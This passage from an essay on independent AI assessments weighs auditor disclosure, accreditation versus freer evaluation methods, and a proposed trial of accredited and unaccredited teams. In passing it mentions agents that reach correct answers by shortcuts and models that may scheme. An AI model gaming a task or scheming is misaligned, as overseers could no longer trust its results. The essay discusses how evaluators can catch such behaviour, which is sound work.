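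The auditor could write a short summary as well, and require the company by contract to use it whenever it cites the audit. Readers also need to know what the auditor asked for and did not get. In Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the evaluator promises to publish which access it requested, which requests OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. Its complete findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

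### Accredited standards now, or freer methods?

People in the field disagree about whether AI assessments should already follow formal standards like these, with an accreditation body checking the assessors. In a White House accord of September 29, 2026, several of the largest AI companies agreed to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore both keep this promise with assessments of very different quality.

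Avani Desai wants assessors to use defined criteria, disclose their commercial relationships and accept independent review of their work, with accreditation where appropriate. She has a stake in this, because Schellman, the company she runs, sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain customers if accreditation became the norm. Her argument can still be right, and OpenAI's four agreements are some evidence for it, since they give the evaluators different periods, materials and rights to publish. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can set different terms for each assessor. The magazine also has a stake, as its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

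The opposing view is that nobody yet knows what the standards should require. In *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, Chen, Rabanser and colleagues write that it is still unclear what makes an evaluation good or even what evaluators need to examine. They add that evaluators now have to study everything an agent did, because it may have reached a correct answer by a shortcut, and that the tools for reading so many records need evaluation themselves. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack left much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than people's. A standard would have to specify whether reading by an AI agent counts as examining a record.

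A premature standard could also preserve a bad test. If a standard written in 2025 had required developers to report scores on SWE-bench Verified, it would have been out of date by February 2026, when OpenAI stopped recommending the benchmark. ISAE 3000 partly guards against this, because it lets an accountant accept an engagement only if suitable criteria exist. Under that rule, an accountant could check today whether a company followed its own release procedure, but might have to decline to assess whether a model is safe from scheming. Applying the rule strictly would leave some of the most important questions to people outside the profession.

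Freer methods also have drawbacks. Without outside rules, the company's own rules tend to apply. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols that the company developed with input from the assessors for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. Specialist evaluators also have an interest in whether accreditation is required, since it would take time and money and might favour large accounting firms.

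Separating rules about conduct from rules about tests resolves much of the disagreement. Conduct rules cover how to draw a sample, count refused items, handle a defect and disclose who paid. They do not depend on the state of AI science, and accountants settled most of them long ago, so there is little reason to wait to adopt them. A rule about which test reveals scheming, however, would be a guess. Some evaluators already work along these lines. Apollo Research bases its principles for embedded evaluations on confirming or refuting developers' specific claims, and says many of these principles adapt auditing practice from other high-stakes industries. Transluce will document its working conditions according to a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum but choose its own methods of analysis.

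Accreditation itself is harder to justify at this stage. An accreditor can check whether an assessor has trained staff and keeps proper records, but TÜV Rheinland was an officially designated certifier throughout the years it passed PIP's factory. Desai acknowledges that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to judge every part of an AI system. She points to a joint offering by the American accountants' institute and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. It combines a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests.

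A trial could show what accreditation adds. Organisers could build realistic company records and test environments, then plant 20 faults in the paperwork, such as late approvals, and 20 in the tests, such as a broken scoring program. Accredited and unaccredited teams would get the same time and access to find them. If accredited teams found more of both kinds, regulators would have good reason to require accreditation soon. If they found more of the paperwork faults but missed most of the test faults, requiring accreditation for the whole assessment would keep out the people best able to find faults in the tests.
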